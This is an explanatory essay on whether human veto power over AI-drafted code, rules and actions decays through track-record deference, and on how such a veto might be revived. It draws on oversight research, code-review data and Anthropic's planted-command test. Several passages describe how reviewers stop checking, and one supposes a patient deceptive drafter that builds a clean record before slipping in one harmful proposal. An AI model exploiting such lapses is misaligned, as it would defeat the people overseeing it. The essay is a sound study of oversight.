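# Whether a lapsed human veto can be revived in a crisis

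## What a veto holder needs in order to say no

In many decisions, one party writes a proposal and another has to approve it before it takes effect. Parliaments, courts, safety regulators and company boards work partly in this way, as do the engineers and officials who now sign off what artificial intelligence (AI) systems write. Suppose an office in a health ministry approves changes to the rules under which hospitals dispense medicines. For two years an AI system has drafted the changes. The office has approved all 400 of them, and no hospital has had cause to complain. Draft 401 then arrives, due to take effect the next day. A cross-reference in its annex would switch off a dosage check for small children. The office has full legal power to refuse the draft, but it has never refused anything.

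A *veto holder*, or reviewer, is a person or body that does not write a proposal but must approve it or can stop it. The *drafter* writes the proposal. Here the drafter is an AI system, but it could also be a ministry, a prosecutor or an aircraft manufacturer. *Routine ratification* means approving nearly every proposal with little or no independent checking. A common cause is *track-record deference*, which means approving a proposal because the drafter's earlier proposals turned out well. A *lapsed veto* is a power to refuse that still exists on paper but that its holder has not used for a long time. *Desuetude* is the legal term for the further step in which long disuse takes away a power's legal force although nobody has repealed the text.

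A *revival* is a use of a lapsed veto that stops or reverses the proposal. A refusal that others ignore or soon undo counts only as an attempted revival.

### Skill, information and standing

To stop draft 401, the office first needs *skill*, the ability to tell a bad proposal from a good one without the drafter's help. Skill can be the only thing missing. The staff may have the whole file and a minister who would back them, and still overlook the cross-reference because none of them has written a dispensing rule by hand in two years. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through doing a task less often, or only with a machine's help. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) causes deskilling, because extended use of AI wears down the attention and judgment that supervision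 requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

*Information* means the facts needed to judge a proposal, and it matters whether anyone besides the drafter supplies them. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides on government requests to wiretap or search suspected foreign agents, shows how information can fail while skill and standing remain. Its members are federal judges, and the government takes their objections seriously. But only the government appears before them, and they rely on its declaration that the facts in a request are sound. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 requests that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The Justice Department then notified the court of 209 errors in them,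 four of which it considered material. A judge who saw only the request had little chance of finding such errors.

The last thing a veto holder needs is *standing*, which means that others accept that the veto holder may refuse and are ready to act on the refusal. The ministry's office might spot the flaw, prove it and refuse the change, but the hospitals' software contractor might install it anyway because, for the past two years, "not approved" has always meant that someone forgot to click.

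*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list. It holds that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power is similar to standing. It excludes what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Epistemic access covers both skill and information, which need different remedies. A training course, for example, does not help a reviewer who sees only the drafter's documents. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, and the paper's example of its failure is a person who monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles and cannot help daydreaming.

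Skill, information and standing describe what a reviewer can do, not what the reviewer wants, so none of them covers fitting intentions. A legislator with all three may still vote for a bad measure out of party loyalty. When a veto fails, it may therefore be hard to tell whether its holder was unable or unwilling to refuse. Design may help a little with intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and suggests that more motivating work could make the right intentions more likely.

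The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something close to these capacities. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, says that organisations using high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Competence and training correspond to skill. Authority is the formal half of standing. The other half is whether colleagues will act on a refusal, which no statute can guarantee. The article does not require a source of facts independent of the system's supplier.

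### Time and the default

How useful these capacities are depends on two conditions, and the first is the time available. The surveillance court's rules require the government to submit a proposed request at least seven days before it wants a ruling, except in emergencies and some other cases. The ministry's office has one day, which may be too little even for a reviewer who would find the cross-reference in a week. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It lists too little reaction time and badly timed interventions among the ways to lose control. If the ministry's office doesn't work out what draft 401 does until Thursday, it will have sensed and decided correctly, but a day too late.

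The other condition is the *default*, which is what happens if the veto holder does nothing. If draft 401 needs a signature, inaction stops it, but if it takes effect at midnight unless someone objects, inaction lets it through. The AI Act contains both arrangements. The European Commission's *Article 14* text provides for overseers who can halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something like it, so the system runs until a person acts. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, the same article says nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control and asylum work where the law considers the double check disproportionate.

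A system that stops by default unless a human approves is safer, but the default protects only against the human's absence. AI agents often pause to ask their users for permission, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they are allowing. They then approve requests by reflex instead of making a decision.

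### What a record without rejections can mean

A record of 400 approvals and no refusals may describe the drafter as much as the office. Perhaps all 400 drafts were good, perhaps the drafter worked out what the office would refuse and left it out, or perhaps the office stopped checking around draft 50. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn against confusing the first possibility with the third, since reviewers may approve most of an AI system's outputs unchanged either because the system is performing well or because the review is ceremonial.

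A clean approval record can hide a lot of earlier adjustment, as it does at the surveillance court. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance that the government filed in 2025. But the government normally submits a proposed application first, and the federal courts' administrative office counts from that earlier stage and includes physical searches. It reported that the court received 257 proposed applications, granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. So 100 applications, or 39 percent, did not go through as first written. These figures include applications that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them, which the count of final applications leaves out.

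In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, described the court's fairly routine process for reviewing applications. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the proposed application, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The lawyer then passes the judge's initial view on to the government, which amends the application, asks for a hearing, proceeds without changes or gives up. From July to September 2013, 24.4 percent of matters ended with substantive changes that followed from the court's questions or actions. Walton conceded that it can be a judgment call whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. He also noted that ordinary criminal wiretaps have an even higher approval rate. From 2008 through 2012, judges declined to authorise only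 five of 13,593 requests.

These numbers are good evidence that the court's lawyers and judges read what they receive. They are weaker evidence that a bad application would fail, since 29 requests with a total of 209 errors went through the same court. Even a demanding reviewer can miss what the drafter left out or got wrong.

The explanations can also follow one another in a single office without changing the record. Good drafts lead reviewers to check less, which gives a drafter that used to anticipate objections less reason to do so. AI may add to the problem because developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues see a potential loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Simple calculations of effort and belief show, however, that a reviewer who checks less after a long run of good drafts need not be lazy.

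A high approval rate can mean that the drafter is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, so telling the two apart requires other evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override or escalate, and how many planted errors they find. Planted errors are probably the most informative, because the override rate would be near zero with either a perfect drafter or an inattentive reviewer. Few institutions plant errors, so most veto holders are not tested until they receive a bad proposal. This includes American federal grand juries, which for years almost never refused an indictment.

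### Why the question arises for AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people might keep their formal powers while gradually losing influence. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens too, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Competition also pushes firms to reduce human oversight, because a firm that insists on close oversight may lose to one that does not.

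In the state they describe, many vetoes have lapsed. Politicians still officially make the decisions, but turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards remain but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy. Where people do review an AI system's decision, they may need more AI to do it. People keep the legal power, but the skill and information have moved to the AI systems that draft for them. This is compatible with Chin and colleagues' argument that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the forecast, criticising the scenario's mechanisms and tracing an assumption of uninterrupted AI progress through accounts of this kind.

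Whether a lapsed veto can be revived affects how bad the lapse would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to take them back, and a veto is one of those ways if it still works when its holder finally tries to use it.

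Much current policy rests on the hope that human oversight will work. The AI Act treats it as a backstop, particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the law's other requirements. This duty is not yet in force. The Council of the EU's June 2026 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives new start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a specialist complains that too many people regard human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human looks over the output. Kasneci and Kasneci call the worst version "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently.

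### The nine cases

AI systems have not been drafting important proposals for long enough to show how often the backstop would hold. Older institutions have a longer history of unused vetoes. The nine cases below come from the review of AI-written code and rules, medicine, air defence, aircraft certification, a company boardroom, heads of state, two national legislatures and the grand jury. In some, a revived veto held, as when South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law in December 2024. In others it failed, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and he was back within days. Others concern only one capacity a veto holder needs. The studies of doctors, for instance, measure skill and involve no veto.

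This variety allows comparisons between a refusal that lacked standing and one that had it, or between a reviewer who lacked facts and one who lacked skill. It does not give a reliable success rate, because cases come to notice when someone tried to refuse or something went visibly wrong. A bad proposal that passed and did slow, scattered harm leaves little to study, as does one that its drafter dropped after a telephone call. Also, with only nine cases, changing one success to a failure would move the rate by eleven percentage points.

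## Why a long run of good proposals makes the next one hard to reject

After 400 good drafts, even a conscientious reviewer in the health ministry's office has a reason to check draft 401 less. That record also makes warnings less believable and refusals harder to defend.

### Why the reviewer stops looking

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, and neither knows at first what any of them is worth. Each can put effort into finding out. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e* and the superior with probability *E*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth *B*. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends the project that is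 best for him, and she accepts it because choosing on her own might turn out worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps her formal authority.

Here the superior is the reviewer and the subordinate is the drafter. The reviewer's expected benefit from accepting a proposal blindly depends on α, which measures how far the two parties' interests agree. In a simple version of the model, α is the chance that the same project is best for both, and the drafter's favourite is worth nothing to the reviewer when they disagree. An uninformed reviewer can therefore expect α*eB*, while an informed one gets *B*. The gain from becoming informed is the difference, *B*(1 − α*e*). The reviewer increases her effort until the burden of a little more effort would equal the benefit she expects from it.

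Aghion and Tirole don't give a formula for the cost of effort. Suppose it is *BE*²/2, so each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. The reviewer's best choice is then *E* = 1 − α*e*. She learns the facts 19 percent of the time if *e* and α are both 0.9, but only about 2 percent of the time if both are 0.99. A long run of good proposals is evidence that *e* and α are both high, so it moves a sensible reviewer from 19 percent towards 2 percent.

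On average this makes her better off, raising her expected payoff net of effort from 83 to 98 percent of *B*. But she now catches only one in fifty of the proposals that suit the drafter and not her, down from one in five with the weaker drafter. The rates are lower still for a reviewer who starts work only when a draft arrives, as most veto holders do. A draft arrives only if the drafter has found something, so *e* drops out of the calculation and effort becomes 1 − α, which is 10 percent with the weaker drafter and 1 percent with the better one.

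In the model, the drafter works harder when the reviewer interferes less, because she overrules fewer of his proposals. His extra work raises *e*, which further reduces her reason to check. Aghion and Tirole regard this initiative as valuable, and find that a firm does best to give a superior more subordinates than she can supervise well, because overload makes it believable that she won't interfere. If the cost above applies to her total effort, a reviewer with ten of the weaker drafters learns the facts about each one's work only 1.9 percent of the time. An AI system that writes ten times as many drafts would have much the same effect.

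Urgency also reduces checking. When delay is harmful, the reviewer investigates for less time before giving in, and if α is high enough she approves at once. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modeling it formally, that a drafter whose proposal is bad for the reviewer may gain by sending it late, so lateness could be a reason to look harder. Draft 401 arrived the day before it was due to take effect.

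All these figures depend on the assumption that a mismatched proposal is no worse for the reviewer than doing nothing, which is a serious limit because vetoes exist mainly to stop proposals that are worse than nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that the result changes if a project can do net harm. The reviewer can then withhold approval until the drafter provides verifiable evidence that rules the harmful project out. She also has more reason to look for herself. If a mismatched proposal leaves her worse off by 10*B*, then in the simultaneous version her best effort with the better drafter rises from 2 to about 12 percent. She would still let about 88 percent of the harmful proposals through unread.

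A reviewer who rarely intervenes may still know exactly what she is approving. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, and they distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping.

### Why nobody believes the alarm

A reviewer who reads very little may still get a warning, perhaps from a colleague or an automatic check. How much she should believe it depends on how likely the proposal was to be bad before the warning came. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate. Suppose she starts by treating every error rate from zero to 100 percent as equally likely for the drafter. After *n* good proposals and no bad ones, the chance that the next one is bad is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 5 percent after 18 good proposals and 0.1 percent after 998.

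Suppose a check flags 80 percent of bad proposals and 5 percent of good ones. If 5 percent of proposals are bad, 1,000 proposals include 50 bad ones, of which the check flags 40. It also flags 47 or 48 of the 950 good ones, so about 46 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the check still raises about 50 false alarms, and only 1.6 percent of its alarms are correct. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but its alarms are much less convincing when the drafter has a better record.

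An alarm that is nearly always false can still justify a rejection. If rejecting a good proposal does 1 unit of harm and approving a bad one does 100, then after 998 good proposals and an alarm, approval has an expected harm of 1.58 and rejection 0.98. The reviewer should therefore reject, even though she will be wrong 98 times in 100. If approving a bad proposal does only 10 units of harm, approval has an expected harm of 0.16 and she should approve. With this check, approval and rejection break even when a bad proposal does (*n* + 1)/16 units of harm, where *n* is the number of good proposals so far, so the threshold rises linearly with the length of the record.

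| Good proposals so far | Chance that the next is bad | Chance that an alarm is right | Reject if a bad proposal costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 46% | 1.2 wrong rejections |
| 400 | 0.25% | 3.8% | 25 wrong rejections |
| 998 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 62 wrong rejections |

Wrongly rejecting a draft would probably delay a rule change by a week, while wrongly approving one could poison a child. Most people would consider the wrong approval far more than 25 times as bad, so the ministry's office should act on the alarm and stop draft 401, even though such an alarm is wrong 96 percent of the time.

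It may also be able to hold the draft and check it again. After 998 good proposals, a second alarm from an equally accurate check raises the chance that the proposal is bad from 1.6 to about 20 percent, provided that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Checks by two people who rely on the same summary from the drafter are not independent. A power to delay is therefore valuable to a reviewer who can use the time to consult someone else.

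### When a clean record is weak evidence

Laplace's rule treats each past proposal as a fair test that the drafter passed, even when nobody would have noticed a failure. The errors in the 29 surveillance requests, for example, were discovered only after an audit. Suppose that only one bad proposal in ten causes visible trouble. Then 998 proposals without visible trouble provide about as much evidence as 100 that someone has properly checked, and the chance that the next one is bad is about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. An alarm is then right 14 percent of the time, and the break-even point falls from 62 to about 6. If a bad proposal does 10 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the reviewer should now reject instead of approving.

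The rule also assumes that the next proposal resembles the earlier ones. If the office's 400 drafts were routine changes and draft 401 is its first emergency order in an epidemic, it is unclear how many of the 400 should count. If none do, the rule gives a one-in-two chance that the order is bad, which is surely too high, since an office that drafts routine rules well has some general competence. Counting all 400 gives 0.25 percent, which is too low, and no formula determines where between the two the right figure lies.

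The drafter may also behave differently when more is at stake. A government department has little reason to mislead about dispensing rules, but it may have plenty of reason when a proposal concerns its own survival or budget. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α can be high for routine business and low in a crisis. A drafter who wants one harmful proposal approved has a motive to make all the earlier ones good. An honest drafter and a patient dishonest one could both produce 998 good proposals, and the record would then be no help in telling them apart.

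### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

So far the reviewer has become inattentive by calculation, but laboratory experiments suggest that people also do so without calculating. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments that found the same pattern with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

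Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which describes it as stubborn. It may get much worse as targets become rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs drew on millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. After 998 good proposals, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is bad at 0.1 percent, which is in the second group.

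Searchers probably miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and describes a consistent finding that this threshold moves while people's ability to tell a target from a distractor stays much the same. Searchers may also give up sooner. Under the alarm calculation, raising the threshold is right if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In cancer screening they plainly aren't, yet experts raise it too. A reviewer can therefore stop refusing drafts while still being able to recognise bad ones, and more training in recognising them would not fix that.

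Feedback seems to drive much of the change. In one set of experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, novices and experts looked for rare abnormal blood cells. Both groups became more reluctant to report one when the experimenters told them after each answer whether it was right, but without this feedback their threshold did not move significantly. In some tasks where people sort single items into categories without feedback, they even start to include milder cases in the category that has become rare. An office that hears after every approval that all went well is getting the kind of feedback that makes people more reluctant to object. An office that never learns how its approvals turned out might become fussier instead, though nobody has tested this on people who review draft rules.

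Researchers disagree about how serious the effect is and what causes it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are slips of the hand. People get used to answering "nothing there", answer too fast, and catch the mistake if they can correct their last response. That would be a reason to let reviewers withdraw an approval for a few hours after giving it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention, which suggests that shorter shifts or more varied work might help. Asking reviewers to try harder looks less promising. Wolfe, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, suggests that about half of the cancers that screening misses may go unseen because cancer is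 rare, and that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this.

Visual search tasks are only a rough guide to how people use a veto. A searcher looks for a few seconds at a picture in which any target is visible, while a reviewer may spend hours on a draft law and still miss a flaw that can be found only by also reading the annex of another law.

### Who gets the blame for overruling a machine

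A reviewer who spots the flaw and believes the alarm still has to justify a refusal to other people. After 998 good proposals, most refusals would be mistaken, so she should expect to defend many mistakes. The best evidence on how others would judge those mistakes comes from mock juries that assess doctors who go against an AI system's advice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had American adults each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every story the treatment harmed the patient. The 1,356 participants who remained after exclusions rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

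When the system recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and doctors who rejected it scored 3.87. That gap is unsurprising, since the doctors who rejected the advice also departed from normal practice. The stories about the unusual dose are closer to a veto. A doctor who rejected the fivefold dose and gave the normal one scored 4.55, slightly less than the 5.09 for a doctor who followed the system's advice, so returning to ordinary practice did not protect the doctor.

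In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups again thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. Rejecting scored 4.74 and accepting 5.45 among the Americans, compared with 4.73 and 5.24 among the German public and 5.31 and 6.03 among the doctors. For unusual advice, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were equivalent.

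The later study weakens the case for a general penalty on refusal. A doctor who overrules strange advice is no worse off than one who follows it, and the American gap for standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common, but the ratings have not moved that way so far. Still, neither experiment found that people reward a doctor for resisting a machine. Every story in both experiments also included harm, so the results cover only refusals that ended badly. In practice, a correct refusal may go unnoticed because the patient recovers and nobody sues, so a reviewer's mistaken refusals are likely to attract more attention than her correct ones.

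A second line of experiments found a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study, led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher there, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a case of bleeding in the brain, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Half did so when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the system had found it. People judged the same error much more harshly when it contradicted a correct AI finding.

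Bernstein's team also found two things that reduce the blame. The first is telling people how often the AI system is wrong. In the story where both the system and the radiologist missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were told what proportion of the system's all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to treat AI as magic. But this information is least available when a reviewer needs it most, because a drafter with 998 good proposals and no known bad ones has an observed error rate of zero.

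The other is visible effort. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, again about a missed brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, 75 percent of jurors blamed the radiologist, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had looked twice. A veto holder may likewise gain some standing by recording an independent check before refusing. However, none of these jurors judged an official, a director or a legislator, and in politics people may care more about whose side a refusal helps than about how careful it was.

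### When people turn against the machine

People sometimes trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, cited by Tobia and colleagues) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it forecast better than a person did. They called this *algorithm aversion*. By Laplace's rule, one bad proposal after 998 good ones should raise the estimated chance that the next will be bad from 0.1 to only about 0.2 percent. Abandoning the drafter would be an overreaction, unless the error shows that the drafter has changed and its old record no longer applies.

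Which tendency prevails seems to depend largely on whether people see the errors. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Only 18.5 percent thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These radiologists often saw the tool make mistakes, and they could compare its results with their own reading of the scan. Reviewers of AI-written code often have less evidence of failure, and Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that they approved more of it as they gained experience.

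Who is judging also matters. Mock jurors in the study by Tobia and colleagues rated doctors who followed the system's advice as the most reasonable, even though the jurors knew that advice had been wrong. Perhaps people are less forgiving of an algorithm they use themselves than of somebody else's decision to trust one.

People's stated trust may also differ from their behavior. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal about managed health care, that an AI system's mistake can lead radiologists into an error they would not have made without the system. The radiologists in the survey might therefore defer to their tool more often than they think.

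Algorithm aversion usually comes too late to help a lapsed veto. It sets in after people see a failure, so it is more likely to protect against the second bad proposal than the first. If draft 401 goes through and a hospital overdoses a child as a result, the office will probably read draft 402 very carefully.

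## People who approve AI-written code and AI-drafted rules

Programmers already review AI drafts in large numbers. AI agents write changes to software and submit them as *pull requests*, proposals that the people running the project can approve, comment on or send back. The website GitHub hosts many such projects publicly and keeps a dated record of every review, so researchers can follow one reviewer from their first AI-written pull request to their hundredth.

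### Seven months of code review

Yu and colleagues used this record to find out whether reviewers become more lenient towards AI agents with experience. Their data came from fairly popular projects and covered five coding agents. Of the 2,494 people who had reviewed the agents' pull requests, 400 had done so at least ten times, and these 400 wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period and compared the two.

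Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of the early reviews to 36.8 percent of the late ones. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and the rest did not change. When reviews are ordered by the reviewer's experience, requests for changes, the nearest thing in code review to a veto, fell from 11.2 percent of the first tenth to 5.6 percent of the last.

Between the same two tenths, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent. This larger increase is less reliable than the one between the early and late periods, because a few heavy users may account for much of the last tenth. Fifty-two people wrote 50 or more reviews each, while the median reviewer wrote 17.

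Even in the last tenth, just over half of the reviews were comments that neither approved the change nor asked for a new version. Fifty-two of the 400 reviewers never approved anything an agent wrote, and only five approved everything. The health ministry's office, which gave 400 approvals out of 400, is much closer to a lapsed veto.

Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments they attached to particular lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell by 28 percent. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before.

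The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review, by contrast, rose from 3.9 hours in the early period to 13.5 hours in the late one. This includes the time before anyone looked at the request, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or were putting off routine AI changes, or that agents had begun submitting at different times of day.

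### Justified trust, workload or habit

The reviewers' growing leniency seems to be specific to AI-written code. The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8 percent of the human work and 30.7 percent of the agents' work. By June the human figure had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the agents' figure was about ten points higher. However, this comparison uses monthly totals rather than tracking individual reviewers, because very few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code in both periods.

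Easier work does not seem to explain the rise either, at least if size is a fair measure of difficulty, because the median AI-written change stayed about the same length. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But each reviewer's experience grows as the date advances, so with a median of 17 reviews per person, the two effects are hard to separate.

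Yu and colleagues also looked at 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approval rates in this group rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, while the fourth agent had too little data. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since one agent's improvement is unlikely to have raised approval of the others. But the agents could also have all improved together, as their developers updated all four that year.

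Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for these results. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is usually good and come to trust it more. They may have had too much work, so requests waited longer and were then approved. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less because earlier approvals had gone well. The researchers favour habituation because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that justified trust alone would lead people to approve more but inspect as closely as before.

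That argument is not very strong. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a sensible reviewer inspects a reliable drafter's work less, so reduced effort may reflect justified trust. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection, because many point out faults, and someone who reads every line of better code will have less to write.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. The study has no measure of code quality, which would be needed to tell whether they did. The data also don't show how many of the additional approvals were mistakes, or whether any of the changes was dangerous. They suggest, however, that scrutiny of AI-written work can decline within months, even among people who still don't approve most of what they see.

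Mitchell and colleagues summarise a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who supervise coding agents. To save effort, these developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks of small parts of a program. Both shortcuts usually work, but the agent writes the plan and may write the tests too, so a developer who relies on them has little information from any other source. Developers also became "cognitively distant" from the code, which made even simple problems harder to find and fix. Experience gave only limited protection, since even experts could rely too much on an agent when they used it to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

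### The dangerous command that most testers approved

A coding agent can also ask for approval while it works. Claude Code, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can delete files, install software and run other commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it waits for permission before taking such actions. The user then holds a veto with a safe default, because the action doesn't go ahead if they don't respond.

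Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone do not show carelessness, but many users have also chosen to be asked less often or not at all. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

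To see how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

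This is the planted-error test that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, and it is closer than the code-review data to the situation of a reviewer facing a rare and seriously bad proposal. The testers did poorly, but there are reasons not to apply the result directly to other veto holders. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who reached their fiftieth request may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

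Records of real use suggest that the problem extends beyond paid testers. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Flagged sessions are more likely to contain problems, and an AI model did the grading, so this figure is not an estimate of how often manual approval fails in general.

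The planted commands were also easy to judge. A professional who stopped to read one would probably have recognised the danger, so the failure seems to have been more one of attention than of skill. Judging draft 401 would also take skill. But an office with a day to study one draft has more reason to concentrate than a programmer answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. The experiment also took place within single sessions, so it did not measure the effect of two years without a bad draft.

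### Interrupting instead of approving

The same users who approve 97 percent of permission requests reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse an AI system when asked about something they care about. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user can judge best, whereas a permission request often concerns one technical step in a long series. However, many of the rejected plans may have been harmless plans that the user disliked, so the figure is not evidence that people notice dangerous ones. Someone who approves a good plan and then stops watching is also relying on the agent to follow it, which is the first shortcut Dhanorkar and colleagues describe.

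Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces some results from Anthropic's early 2026 study of Claude Code. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to an instruction), while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives the same study's figures for automatic approval. New users let the agent do everything without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

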